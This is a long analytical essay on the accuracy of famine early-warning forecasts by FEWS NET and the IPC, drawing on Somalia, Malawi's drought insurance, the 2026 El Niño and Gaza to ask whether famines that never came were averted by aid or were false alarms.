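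The IPC also didn't have to forecast as far ahead. Most of its projections covered months two to five after publication, while FEWS NET's covered roughly months four to eight. Three IPC assessments from June 2021 to July 2022, during a long drought, are missing from the comparison because the IPC didn't provide them by district. The IPC's advantage of 2.7 percentage points is too small to show that it forecasts better.

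### Why do severe forecasts overshoot?

In Somalia, both organisations were least accurate when they projected serious hunger and most accurate when they projected Phase 2. Fewer than half of their projections of Phase 3 or Phase 4 were right, and Phase 4 projections were followed more often by a milder assessment than by a matching one. Their wrong projections of Phase 1 or 2 were usually too optimistic. Backer and Billing describe a similar pattern across 25 countries, where projections become less accurate and overestimates more common as hunger becomes more severe.

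However, outside researchers commissioned by the IPC found no systematic tendency for its projections to run above or below later assessments, according to EDGE Lab (2024), the research group of one of the researchers. Even in Somalia, the IPC's projections were only slightly higher on average than its current assessments (2.30 versus 2.28 on the five-phase scale). The evidence of overshooting is stronger for FEWS NET.

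Because forecasts are imperfect, severe ones would tend to overshoot and mild ones to undershoot even if no aid came and the forecasters had no bias. Phase 5 is the top of the scale, so a wrong Phase 5 forecast is always too severe, and the reverse is true of Phase 1. The districts that look worst will also include a few that look bad only because of a faulty rainfall forecast or a misleading price report, and those will tend to turn out milder than forecast.

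Krishnamurthy Reddiar read FEWS NET's outlooks and attributed 79 percent of the errors in the Horn of Africa to inaccurate drought forecasts and 13 percent to unrest and conflict. The main seasonal forecast for the region gives separate chances of below-normal, near-normal and above-normal rain. If forecasters knew nothing, each chance would be 33 percent. In practice, the published chance of the most likely category ranges only from 33 to 45 percent. FEWS NET's analysts build their scenario on that category, so even at 45 percent their rainfall assumption is more likely to be wrong than right.

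FEWS NET's overestimates in Somalia outnumber its underestimates by more than two to one, which random error doesn't easily explain. Aid may have averted some of the forecast crises, forecasters may lean towards caution, or the records may understate how bad conditions were. All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

If aid is the main cause of the errors, forecasts should prove too pessimistic when more aid arrives than forecasters expected, and too optimistic when less arrives. Overestimates should be rare where fighting keeps agencies out, but Krishnamurthy Reddiar found that they were most common in areas prone to conflict, such as South Sudan. The dissertation suggests that analysts may be extremely cautious about such places, or that the warnings may have brought enough aid to reduce hunger. Deciding between these explanations would require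 local records of what agencies delivered.

Backer and Billing came closest to testing the effect of aid directly. They examined how forecast accuracy varied with humanitarian assistance, climate and violent conflict, and report in their summary that all three appear connected to the pattern of errors. The connection with aid is suggestive but not conclusive, because aid goes mostly to places in serious danger, where forecasting is hardest. Forecasts could be less accurate in districts that receive more aid even if the aid prevented nothing.

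The recent funding cuts offer another test. If unexpected aid had been keeping hunger below the forecasts, overestimates should become rarer as donors have less extra aid to give. Seyffer and colleagues found no clear trend in the direction of forecast errors for Somalia up to the end of 2025. But they weren't looking for an effect of the cuts, and they had few pairs of maps from the year with the least funding.

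If caution is the main cause, forecasts should be too high whether or not aid arrives, and two forecasters watching the same district could differ. In Somalia, FEWS NET's and the IPC's current assessments were almost identical on average, at 2.26 and 2.28, but FEWS NET's projections averaged 2.43 and the IPC's 2.30. Both organisations faced the same droughts and aid deliveries, so aid alone can't easily explain the difference. Seyffer and colleagues see the overestimates as sensible precaution, because missing a crisis can lead to deaths. But FEWS NET says it projects the most likely outcome, so deliberate caution would depart from its own method. Its longer lead time could also explain some of the difference, because agencies have planned and funded less of their aid eight months ahead than three months ahead, which leaves a forecaster looking further ahead with less aid to count.

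In Somalia, the largest errors came mostly towards the end of the 2017 and 2021–2023 droughts or just afterwards. Seyffer and colleagues suggest that forecasters expected the effects of drought to last longer than they did. But relief operations may also be at their largest at the end of a drought, so aid could be another explanation for the errors.

The forecast errors during the Covid-19 pandemic look more like misjudgement than an effect of aid. FEWS NET's accuracy fell furthest in its mid-2020 forecasts for that autumn, when it projected Emergency in parts of Yemen and Sudan that never reached it. Bertetti and colleagues attribute most of that error to forecasters overestimating how quickly and how badly the pandemic would affect hunger. They did not adjust for aid, so they can't rule out that it helped, but it would be natural for forecasters facing an unfamiliar shock to overestimate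 the danger.

If the recorded outcomes are too mild, surveys of diets, child malnutrition and deaths should show worse conditions than the official phase. Forecasts of Phase 4 should then look more accurate when researchers score them against those surveys. EDGE Lab reports that IPC working groups tend to count fewer people in crisis than the underlying indicators suggest. This would make forecasts overshoot only if analysts were more reluctant to record severe hunger than to forecast it, since equal reluctance would cancel out. Bertetti and colleagues mention WFP's food consumption surveys as an alternative benchmark, but they used FEWS NET's own assessments on the grounds that any single indicator captures only one part of hunger.

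## What happens when a warning is missed or ignored?

Early warning can fail in three ways. The first two are missed alarms, in which forecasters don't see a crisis coming or a preset trigger doesn't release money in a crisis it was designed for. If the trigger relies on the wrong data, more generous donors can't fix it. The third is an ignored warning, in which the forecast is right but aid doesn't arrive in time, so better forecasting can't fix the problem.

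FEWS NET missed about a third of the deteriorations in Krishnamurthy Reddiar's study of the Horn of Africa. Forecasters may be especially likely to miss crises during war. *Famine Early Warning and Information Systems in Conflict Settings* (2019) examines how far the official analysis of four recent famines or near-famines dealt with the conflict and with whether anyone intended people to starve.

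But many well-known crises followed correct forecasts, and Somalia's 2011 famine is the clearest case. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, counts Niger's 2005 crisis among them and notes that a 1995 book had already documented such cases in Ethiopia, Sudan, Chad, Mali and Kenya.

### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

In mid-2010, hunger was falling in southern Somalia after an exceptionally good rainy season. In August, FSNAU warned that these gains could easily reverse. FEWS NET forecast that La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to East Africa, could badly damage the harvest due in February. Chris Hillbruner, a food security specialist at FEWS NET, recalled in Third World Resurgence that his team had been "very confident" the October–December rains would be poor. The rains turned out to be the worst in thirty years by some measures.

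Nur, Busili and colleagues, in *2011 famine in South Somalia*, list the warnings that followed. These are some of them:

| Date | What FEWS NET and FSNAU reported |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2010 | Supporting families' livelihoods now could soften the effects of La Niña |
| 16 December 2010 | A severe crisis would continue across most of the south, given the restrictions on aid |
| 26 January 2011 | Crops had failed, and people and animals were short of water |
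| 15 March 2011 | The next rains would probably be poor too, and the crisis would worsen |
| 6 May 2011 | The April rains had been poor |
| 20 June 2011 | Food prices had reached a record high after two poor seasons |

FEWS NET's *East Africa Food Security Alert*, issued on 15 March 2011, warned that famine was possible in farming areas of Juba and Hiran if the March–May rains fell below half the average. Forecasters expected 60 to 80 percent of average rainfall. Acute malnutrition in those areas had already passed 25 percent the previous December. The alert described existing aid as inadequate and called for large-scale emergency assistance.

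The rains failed. In July, surveyors found that 58 percent of young children in farming and herding families in the Bay region were acutely malnourished. In riverside farming areas of Lower Shabelle, 6.1 people in every 10,000 were dying each day, three times the famine threshold. The UN declared famine in two areas on 20 July and in four more over the next two months.

Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012*, estimated that the emergency killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012. ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)* gives a range of 244,000 to 273,000 and reports that just over half of the dead were children under five. These deaths were in addition to roughly 290,000 expected without the emergency, according to FSNAU's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died*.

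Deaths began to rise in late 2010, well before the relief effort started. They peaked at about 30,000 a month between May and August 2011, according to UNHCR's *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*. At that rate, around 80,000 people died between the start of May and the day the UN declared famine.

Bailey reports that FEWS NET and FSNAU published 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings between August 2010 and the declaration. Donors barely responded to these forecasts. Funding for the Somalia appeal stayed flat in the months before the declaration, below the level of recent years, and agencies didn't ask for more. Donors had given $309 million by 20 July, and they gave another $316 million in the next month. Chungmann Kim's evidence from Afghanistan, where aid rose after the IPC raised a region's current phase, fits the same pattern of donors responding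 to an announcement that conditions were already terrible.

### Why did the aid come so late?

In *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, Seal and Bailey (2013) argue that agencies can act on a warning only if five conditions hold. The agencies must be present in the area and have access to the people at risk, enough money, the capacity to run programmes, and protection from prosecution. All five were in serious doubt in south-central Somalia.

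WFP had pulled out in January 2010 after repeated attacks on its staff and a UN finding that armed groups, including al-Shabaab, were diverting food aid. Al-Shabaab, which controlled the worst-affected areas, then banned WFP from returning. Other agencies made no plans to fill the gap. Under American law, aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached al-Shabaab. Funding for the region halved between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States withdrew support.

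Médecins Sans Frontières, the International Committee of the Red Cross and several Islamic charities kept limited access to al-Shabaab's territory before and during the famine. They worked largely outside the UN-led aid system, which depended on Western donors and had ties to the forces fighting al-Shabaab.

Hillbruner and Grainne Moloney of FSNAU put more weight on how donors treat warnings. In FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012), they argue that however good the forecasts are, preventable emergencies will continue unless donors have incentives to act early. Seal and Bailey, drawing on their work, add that donors struggled with probabilistic forecasts, that nobody gave them definite figures for future deaths, and that too few people campaigned for action. Hillbruner and Moloney had an interest in defending the warnings because their own organisations had issued them.

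Bailey reached a similar view after interviewing 30 people from donors, agencies and early warning systems. An official who funds a response to a crisis that never comes can be blamed for wasting public money. If the money averts a real crisis, the official gets little credit, because it is hard to show that the forecasters hadn't exaggerated. So officials wait for certainty. One donor described a February 2011 warning as "not useful to unlock resources". Slow responses from Britain and the United States also made Australia less likely to act early, because it looked to them for guidance, according to an Australian government evaluation, DFAT's *The Australian response*.

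The same drought struck Kenya and Ethiopia, where al-Shabaab wasn't in charge, and too little early aid arrived there too, despite accurate warnings. Sanctions and lack of access therefore can't fully explain the delay. In Kenya, agencies held back partly because they hoped the next rains would be better. But the drought led to famine only in Somalia, which suggests that war and the restrictions on aid made the delay much deadlier there.

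Familiarity may also have played a part. Hillbruner thought the world had grown used to high levels of hunger in southern Somalia, according to KFF's *FAO, Famine Early Warning Systems Network Release Report Estimating Death Toll*. Donors who see a red map every year won't be much alarmed by another one.

### The drought insurance that didn't pay

Seal and Bailey suggested releasing money through pre-agreed triggers, so that aid wouldn't have to wait for politicians. Malawi tried a version of this in 2015, paying $4.7 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that insures governments. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), written for the charity ActionAid, describes the policy and what went wrong. ActionAid opposes this kind of insurance, but the insurer's own account describes the same central error.

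The insurer's model decides whether to pay in four steps:

1. It uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a chosen crop got enough water over its growing season.
2. Where the crop didn't, it uses fixed data on poverty and vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought affected.
3. It converts that number into the cost of helping them, at about $42 a person in Malawi.
4. If the total passes a threshold, the insurer pays a share of the excess.

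Malawi's threshold was $58.58 million, or about 1.39 million people, and the most it could receive was $30 million.

A severe El Niño drought followed. In April 2016 the president declared a state of emergency, and in May the government, UN agencies and charities estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model estimated 20,594, all in two central districts, and Malawi received nothing. Fieldworkers, however, had found the south worst affected.

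The model assumed that farmers were growing maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. African Risk Capacity (2016) and Malawian researchers surveyed households and found that many farmers had switched to a variety that takes 90 days. The faster maize is riskier because, if a dry spell comes when the plants most need water, there is less time for later rain to make up for it. The rains of 2015–16 were especially badly timed for this variety.

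Correcting the crop raised the estimate to about 2 million people. Helping them at $42 each would cost about $84 million, roughly $26 million over the threshold. The insurer agreed to pay about $8.1 million, just under a third of that excess. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 so that food distribution could start by August. The money arrived in January 2017 and covered about 2 percent of the estimated $395 million cost of the response.

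African Risk Capacity was too generous to its model when it concluded that the model was sound and only the input had been wrong. Even the corrected figure was less than a third of the official count, although the two don't measure quite the same thing, since the model left out the effects of the previous year's floods and of rising food prices. The insurer also made its correction after the outcome was known. It looked for a faulty input because the estimate was implausible, so the improved fit is weak evidence of how the model would do in the next drought.

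Testing could have found the model's weak point, but the World Bank began its test only in November 2016, after the policy had failed. *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis* (Bavandi, 2017), which reports the test, ranked the length of the crop's growing season as the largest source of uncertainty for maize in Malawi. Changing a single input could shift the estimated cost in a bad year by $115 million, compared with an average estimate of $78 million for such years.

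According to Reeves, the insurer suggested that the modellers may have made the mistake because they concentrated on reproducing past droughts. The model could match those droughts well and still be wrong about 2016, because farmers had since changed what they planted. This is ordinary drift, not a case of a forecast changing its own outcome.

An earlier Malawian scheme had failed for a different reason. It never paid out in four years because it used a national average of drought conditions, and in every drought enough rain fell elsewhere in the country to keep the average from crossing the threshold. A later policy with African Risk Capacity did better, paying $11.2 million in August 2024 after another El Niño drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* (2024). The payout came months after Malawi had declared a state of disaster.

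### Did money come sooner in 2026?

The 2026 El Niño is a good test of whether donors now act earlier, because forecasters predicted it and its worst effects on hunger are expected in 2027. On 18 June, FAO and WFP asked for $202 million to protect 8.8 million people in 22 countries, according to San Antonio Post's *UN seeks $202 million to protect 8.8 million from El Niño*. In July, the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, said CERF was ready to pay out up to $100 million, as allAfrica's *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action* (2026) reported.

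The UN released some money for Madagascar in early September, before conditions there worsened. On 21 October it released $50 million more, and Fletcher warned there were only two weeks left to prepare, according to Arete News' *U.N. releases $50M as extreme El Niño threatens 50M with hunger* (2026). The same day, the World Meteorological Organization said this El Niño could be the strongest on record, with parts of the Pacific up to 3.8°C warmer than average, according to allAfrica's *UN Agencies Appeal for Help to Protect Weakest From Unprecedented El Niño* (2026).

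The FAO and WFP appeal had received about $40 million by 25 September, a fifth of the amount requested, according to the newsletter article *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (Roberts, 2026). This is not an official count, and adding it to CERF's figure could count some money twice, because CERF often pays UN agencies such as FAO and WFP. Roberts also cites an Oxfam estimate that $450 million was available worldwide in October for this El Niño, compared with about $2 billion that donors eventually gave for the one in 2015–16. The comparison is unfair to 2026 because the first figure was counted before the peak, while the second covers the whole crisis.

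Honduras had one of the fastest responses. In March, a forecast triggered its plan, releasing $4 million that CERF had set aside to protect up to 65,000 people. The first harvest failed almost completely across the country's dry regions. By September, the UN and its partners were appealing for $60 million to help 538,000 people, about eight times as many as the early plan could cover. Although the trigger worked, most of the people who needed help had to wait for an ordinary appeal.

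In northeastern Uganda, it's harder to say what failed. The rains stopped in late May, and by October drought had destroyed about 98 percent of crops in the Karamoja region and local officials had confirmed starvation. Roberts writes that forecasters had predicted this months earlier, which would make it an ignored warning. But FAO and WFP added northeastern Uganda to their list of hunger hotspots only in November. Donors can't tell which district will starve from a forecast that El Niño will bring drought to a region, and an aid agency can see a missed alarm in a crisis that a climate forecaster would call an ignored warning.

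Some money came sooner in 2026 than it had in Somalia in 2011. Donors and the UN paid for some protection before the worst hunger, and they paid fastest where they had agreed on the plan in advance. But the early sums were small compared with the need.

### Forecasts look most accurate where aid fails

An ignored warning is unusually easy to check. Little extra aid follows it, so evaluators can compare the forecast with an outcome close to what would have happened without aid. A trigger that doesn't fire is easy to check for the same reason. No payout altered the number of hungry Malawians in May 2016, so the gap between the forecast of 20,594 and the reported 6.5 million was clear. The Somali famine warnings of 2017 and 2022 are much harder to judge, because aid arrived and no famine was declared.

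When aid reaches only one of two countries, the worse forecaster can look like the better one. Suppose each forecaster warns that 100 districts will reach Emergency without aid. In the first country, fighting keeps aid out, and 60 districts reach Emergency. In the second, 80 would have reached Emergency without aid, but aid prevents 50 of these cases, leaving 30. The first forecaster scores 60 percent and the second 30 percent, although the second was right about 80 districts and the first about only 60. An evaluator who relied on these scores would hire the worse forecaster and reward the country where more people went hungry.

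The Somali warnings of 2010–11 had mixed results on this cleaner test. Seal and Bailey call them "sufficient, timely, and robust", and they were as a reason to send aid, but they were less good as exact forecasts. FEWS NET was right about the failure of the late 2010 rains and about the deepening crisis. But in March 2011 it treated famine as a worst case, not the most likely outcome, and it named places in Juba and Hiran, while the UN first declared famine in Bakool and Lower Shabelle.

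So where aid didn't come, the forecast was too mild. Later FEWS NET forecasts for Somalia were more often too severe. We would expect this pattern if aid had averted some of the crises those later forecasts predicted, but a single famine is weak evidence that it did.

Projections include expected aid, so if donors ignore a warning and cancel that aid, the forecast can look too optimistic even if the forecaster was right about the rain, prices and harvest. To get full credit for an ignored warning, a forecaster has to predict that it will be ignored or publish a separate forecast of the outcome without aid. FSNAU came close to this in December 2010, when it based its forecast of a continuing crisis on the existing restrictions on aid.

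Ignored warnings are also a biased sample of all warnings. They are probably most common where fighting keeps agencies out or donors distrust whoever is in charge, and forecasting in such places differs from forecasting a drought in a peaceful country. Although FEWS NET's record in southern Somalia in 2011 is a fair test of its forecasting there, it doesn't reliably show how often FEWS NET would be right about Malawi.

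## Was a famine that never came averted, or a false alarm?

When a predicted famine doesn't arrive, forecasters tend to credit the aid and critics tend to blame the forecast. The missing famine is consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them takes other evidence. Four questions help:

1. Did the predicted causes occur? If forecasters expected famine because the rains would fail, and then it rained, aid isn't needed to explain why no famine came.
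2. Did aid arrive early enough, and was there enough of it? Food that arrives after hunger has started to fall can't have started the fall.
3. What happened in similar places that aid didn't reach? If they escaped famine too, the aid probably mattered less.
4. How many people died anyway? The answer doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, but it shows how much of the disaster happened regardless.

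Published records are often enough for rough answers. More exact ones need the statistical methods covered later.

### Overshoots that aid doesn't explain

Bertetti and colleagues attribute FEWS NET's poor accuracy in Somalia to the unexpectedly heavy rain of late 2019, which ended the drought behind the forecast. An evaluator therefore hardly needs to know how much food agencies delivered that season to explain the error. But if the floods that followed had pushed a district into the phase FEWS NET forecast, the forecast would have counted as correct even though it was based on drought.

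The mid-2020 forecasts for Yemen and Sudan are a less clear case, because the predicted cause, the pandemic, did occur but led to less hunger than FEWS NET had assumed. An evaluator therefore has to check both whether the predicted event happened and whether it did as much damage as forecasters expected. Aid could have helped in both countries, but a mistaken assumption about the pandemic, shared across countries, is a simpler explanation for the errors than several unexpectedly successful relief operations.

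In 2016, Ethiopia had the world's largest number of people short of food, mainly because of an El Niño drought. Agencies mounted a large response, and the rains that year were also very good. By the following March, the number of people who needed emergency help had fallen by 50 to 60 percent, according to Chemonics International's *3 Questions with Chris Hillbruner* (2017), an interview with the FEWS NET analyst who had warned about Somalia in 2010. The national total can't show how much of that fall was due to food aid and how much to rain, but comparing districts that got only one of the two might.

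### Somalia in 2017

In late 2016, FEWS NET forecast a drought in East Africa that would affect more than twice as many people as the 2011 drought. Large-scale aid was already arriving in Somalia in February 2017, before the rains failed in April, according to *Predicting food shortages*, an article in The Confluence about the network's scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Chris Funk, one of those scientists, says the early aid prevented a famine.

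The predicted cause therefore occurred, and aid came before the worst of it. In 2011, by contrast, donors gave half of their money in the month after the UN declared famine. That year shows what a severe drought did to the same country when aid came late, but the two years also differed in other ways. In 2011, Al-Shabaab and American law kept many agencies out of southern Somalia, and food prices there reached a record high.

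Other countries offer a weaker comparison. Early in 2017, aid officials feared simultaneous famines in Nigeria, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. Parts of South Sudan were in famine by February, and Hillbruner thought famine had probably struck northeast Nigeria the year before and might be continuing in areas that agencies couldn't reach. The contrast with Somalia could mean that aid prevented a famine there, or that war in those places harmed people's food supply more than drought did in Somalia.

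Funk's claim is also stronger than the forecast justified. In March 2017, Hillbruner described only an elevated risk of famine in parts of Somalia. If that risk was 40 percent, for example, Somalia had a 60 percent chance of escaping famine even without extra aid, so we could say at most that aid lowered the risk.

Funk and his colleagues attribute much of the success to better communication, including a series of alerts instead of just one. That can't be the whole explanation, because donors barely reacted to the long run of bulletins before the 2011 famine. Donors may have responded more to the memory of 2011 than to the style of the alerts. The article gives no death toll for 2017, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was.

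### Somalia in 2022 and 2023

The next warning was stronger. On 5 September 2022, FSNAU's *Multi Partner Technical Release on Famine Projection in Bay Region of Somalia* (2022) projected Famine between October and December among farming and herding families in Baidoa and Burhakaba districts and among displaced people in Baidoa town. It presented Famine as the most likely outcome, rather than a worst case, unless significant aid reached the people most in need. The IPC Famine Review Committee had vetted the projection, although its report included a minority report.

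Conditions were already close to famine. By July, 24.9 percent of young rural children and 28.6 percent of young children among newly arrived displaced people were acutely malnourished, according to FEWS NET (2022). The famine threshold is 30 percent. The rural death rate had reached 1.69 per 10,000 people per day, against a threshold of two.

The rains then failed for a fifth season in a row, as predicted, but the aid differed from the forecast. FEWS NET explained at the time that analysts expected very little food aid in the three areas in November and December because of a lack of funds. Yet WFP helped more than four million Somalis a month during that drought. On 13 December, the UN's humanitarian office said that relief teams and host communities had averted famine for the time being, according to UN News' *Somalia* (2022).

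That office coordinates relief, so it was partly judging its own work. WFP's total covers the whole country, not just the three areas. Some of the credit belongs to neighbours who shared food and would probably have done so without any forecast. Even so, this is the best candidate for an averted famine among the cases here, because the forecasters stated their assumptions about aid in advance, the drought went as they expected, and aid turned out differently from what they had assumed.

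The comparison with 2011 doesn't help much in judging whether the response to the September 2022 projection averted a famine. In July 2011, 58 percent of young children in farming and herding families in Bay were acutely malnourished, more than twice the rate of July 2022. But the 2022 surveys took place before the projection, so the response to it can't explain the gap. A better test would compare villages in Bay that agencies reached in late 2022 with villages they couldn't reach.

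The reason famine did not occur in 2023 is harder to identify. In March, FEWS NET still considered famine a credible risk until at least June and expected a sixth poor rainy season (*Somalia Alert*, 2023). The drought ended during 2023, so better rain may explain part of what is credited to aid.

### Deaths below the famine line

No one declared a famine in Somalia in 2022, but the drought probably caused 43,000 excess deaths that year, according to a report described in *Over 43,000 Excess Deaths in Somalia From Drought* (Kaveri, 2023). About half of these deaths were among children under five. The drought caused about 3,600 excess deaths a month, compared with about 13,600 a month during the emergency of 2010–12.

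Because famine is defined by thresholds, a district can lose thousands of people without being in famine. In a district of 200,000 people, the death rate found in rural Bay would mean 34 deaths a day, six below the famine threshold. About 3,000 people would die in three months. At 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day, the upper limit for Phases 1 and 2, about 900 would die in the same period. The district would have some 2,100 extra deaths and still be in Phase 4.

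The thresholds also measure the death rate, not the number of deaths. If a million people have a death rate of 1.5 per 10,000 per day for three months, 13,500 of them die. If 100,000 people have a rate of 2.5 over the same period, 2,250 die, but only this smaller disaster passes the famine threshold for deaths. Anyone who treats "no famine" as "little harm" will therefore judge forecasters too harshly for giving the warning and underestimate the harm when donors pay late.

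### Gaza in spring 2024

In Gaza, hunger came mainly from Israel's war with Hamas, which began in October 2023, and from restrictions on supplies. Drought builds up over months, but the people who control a border crossing can open or close it in a day. This makes hunger there harder to forecast, and the people a forecast is aimed at can quickly prove it wrong.

The March edition of the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2024) projected that famine would emerge by May in Gaza's two northern governorates. Analysts estimated that 55 percent of households there were already in Catastrophe. In January and February, the food entering the north met at most 10 to 15 percent of people's energy needs. Between 5 February and 5 March, 10 to 15 food trucks entered Gaza Governorate, in an area where about 300,000 people remained. The committee said famine was imminent unless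 fighting stopped immediately and agencies got full access.

The June edition of the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2024) found that the available evidence did not indicate famine. It classified the north as Phase 4, with 20 percent of households in Catastrophe, and warned that the risk of famine remained high.

Critics saw the March finding as a failed forecast. *Expert Panel Rejects Claims of Famine in Northern Gaza* (2024), from the Washington think tank FDD, pointed out that the finding had led the UN and many charities to warn of thousands of deaths. Mark Zlochin, a critic of the famine findings, told the news outlet JNS that the committee was using the increase in aid to justify a failed prediction. He argued that conditions in most of Gaza had been improving since December, before the increase. According to Human Rights Voices' *Key Gaza famine report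 cited by UN, ICJ has systematic flaws*, Israel's Health Ministry also objected that the March analysis overlooked growing supplies, relied on unrepresentative surveys and gave no figures for deaths from malnutrition.

The IPC Famine Review Committee replied that one of its main assumptions had stopped being true. Israel opened more crossings, and the flow of food into the north grew steadily from March. By May, enough was entering to feed the people there in principle, although traders brought in much of it and many families had little cash. In *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025), the committee later argued that if a warning leads to action that prevents the projected decline, people should call it "effective, rather than inaccurate". In *Risk of famine remains high in Gaza*, Vos, Gustafson and colleagues also credit the April and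 May deliveries with averting the March scenario.

In the committee's June data, aid was rising in the north but falling in the middle of the Strip, where Israel's offensive in Rafah had disrupted deliveries from early May. Neither side paid much attention to this contrast.

| | Northern governorates | Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis |
|---|---|---|
| Households that had received aid, April | Over 60% | 75% |
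| Households that had received aid, May | Over 80% | About 60% |
| Malnutrition in child screenings, April–May | Fell steeply, to 1% by mid-May | Rose, with results between 1% and 10% |

If conditions had been improving everywhere for some other reason, malnutrition should have fallen in both the north and the middle of the Gaza Strip. Instead, it fell in the north, where aid had increased, and rose in the middle, where aid had decreased. But aid may not explain the whole difference. About a million people had fled to the middle of the Strip, which could have raised malnutrition there by itself. The northern screening centres handed out high-energy biscuits, so the children they measured were probably better fed than others nearby.

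Zlochin's point about earlier improvement is largely correct for the middle and south, where the committee's own indicators of hunger were at their worst in December and January. But the committee had projected famine only in the north, which Zlochin treated as a possible exception. The Health Ministry's complaint about surveys also has some merit, because the northern results in the March analysis came from telephone interviews with 104 households.

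The evidence on deaths is harder for the committee to explain. A telephone survey of 1,104 households across Gaza asked about deaths since 1 January, a period that includes the weeks when famine was supposedly approaching. It found 0.55 deaths per 10,000 people per day, including violent deaths. This average covers several months and the whole Strip, so it could hide a short peak in the north, but it gives no sign that deaths from hunger were nearing famine levels.

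Refugees International's *Untangling the Reality of Famine in Gaza* defends the March warning by arguing that researchers usually confirm famine deaths only afterwards, so a useful warning has to come before the proof. This is a good reason for issuing the warning, but it isn't evidence that the forecast was right.

Famine may have occurred without anyone being able to confirm it. FEWS NET judged in May 2024 that famine was possibly under way in northern Gaza during April. On 4 June, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) said it lacked the data to decide whether to endorse that analysis, which is weaker than the rejection in FDD's headline. *Was There a Famine in Gaza in 2024?* (Institute of Development Studies, 2024) notes that WFP and others maintained there had been a famine in April and May.

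More food probably halted a steep decline in northern Gaza. The committee had said that only a ceasefire and full access would prevent famine. Gaza got neither, but a partial increase in supplies was apparently enough to keep the north out of famine. The March forecast therefore overestimated how much help was needed, even if it was right that conditions were getting worse.

### Gaza after the August 2025 famine finding

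The August 2025 finding differed because it concerned a famine that had already begun. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) classified Gaza Governorate as in Famine, with reasonable evidence, between 1 July and 15 August. Later aid could not change whether that classification was correct. The committee also forecast that famine would spread to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis by the end of September. By then, according to the Food Security Cluster (2025), a group of aid agencies, the number of people in Catastrophe across the Strip would reach 641,000.

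Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) said the committee had shaped its data and methods to support a famine finding. Other critics argued that the analysts had relied mostly on screenings from the first half of July. Human Rights Voices' *Updated Gaza data shows famine claims likely inflated by UN-backed monitor* recounts their claim that, with fuller data, child malnutrition in Gaza City never crossed the 15 percent threshold used for arm measurements.

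The committee reviewed the data and stood by its finding. It said late records had caused only minor differences, and the screenings probably understated malnutrition because many left out children already in treatment. It had applied the same 15 percent threshold since March 2024, and in four of its five reviews had not placed Gaza in the worst malnutrition phase. Alex de Waal, who studies famine, also rejected the charge that the thresholds had changed. Thomas reports in *Israel's claim IPC changed methodology is false, famine expert says* that de Waal told the BBC Israel was preventing aid agencies from collecting data and then complaining about the data.

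The forecast spread doesn't seem to have happened. The increase in supplies to Gaza from early August is a more likely reason than the ceasefire, which began in October, after the forecast period had ended. The number of malnourished children in treatment peaked in August and then declined, which fits. FAO, UNICEF, WFP and WHO (2025) did cite the ceasefire, along with better access for aid and trade, when they announced in December 2025 that no part of Gaza was in famine. The increase in supplies began before the committee published its finding on 22 August, so that publication can't have started it, although an IPC alert on 29 July might have helped.

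The argument resumed in 2026 after a survey of children in Gaza. In June, a UNICEF-led team measured children in the accessible parts of the territory and found that between 0.2 and 0.8 percent were acutely malnourished, depending on the area. In *How a United Nations study shatters the Gaza starvation narrative*, Zlochin (2026) argued that the results undermined the 2025 declaration. Reingold (2026) added in *New UNICEF-Led Data Undermines Claims of Gaza Famine* that about 12 percent of children were stunted (too short for their age), compared with 26 percent across the region.

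UNICEF's *Gaza SMART Survey 2026* (2026) states that its findings provide no information about conditions before or after the survey. In *No, UNICEF report does not contradict Gaza famine declaration*, Lee reports that a UNICEF spokesman said the improvement in nutrition was a result of aid, not a sign that aid had been unnecessary. The epidemiologist Francesco Checchi, who also estimated Somalia's famine deaths, told Lee that nutrition in Gaza began improving in August and September 2025.

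UNICEF and Checchi are right about acute malnutrition. A thin child can recover within weeks or months, and a survey ten months later misses children who have died. Stunting gives the critics a better argument because it lasts longer, but it should be compared with Gaza's own rate before the war, not the regional average. A famine of a few months might also add little to the stunting rate. The survey doesn't prove that aid caused the recovery, since the fighting eased at the same time. Low malnutrition also didn't end the dispute over hunger. In July 2026 the IPC reported that more than 1.2 million Gazans had faced severe food insecurity, and the Israeli authorities rejected this finding (Halabi, 2026, *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*).

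### Could "aid averted it" excuse any forecast?

If forecasters claim success whether or not famine comes, no outcome can count against them. The committee's defence of its Gaza forecasts avoids this problem only because it is conditional. Under that defence, a warning is effective if the action it prompted prevented the decline, which still has to be shown.

The committee offers some evidence of this in a pattern it says it has seen repeatedly in Gaza. Supplies are cut, hunger rises, the IPC issues an alert, more supplies enter, and malnutrition falls a little until the next cut. The repetition makes it plausible that changes in supplies drive malnutrition in Gaza, but it is weaker evidence that the alerts bring in more supplies. Analysts issue alerts when conditions are at their worst, so some improvement would often follow even if nobody read the alerts. Israel was also under diplomatic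 pressure that didn't depend on the IPC.

Forecasters can make their forecasts easier to refute by stating in advance how much aid would change the outcome. The 2022 projection for Somalia applied "in the absence of significant humanitarian assistance", but FSNAU didn't say how many tonnes or how many people fed would count as significant. In November 2024, FEWS NET warned in an alert reproduced by the Food Security Portal that famine would become the most likely outcome in North Gaza without a "dramatic increase" in food supplies. Almost any improvement can look significant or dramatic afterwards. The committee's March 2024 condition for Gaza, a ceasefire and full access, was much clearer, so it's possible to say that it was too strict.

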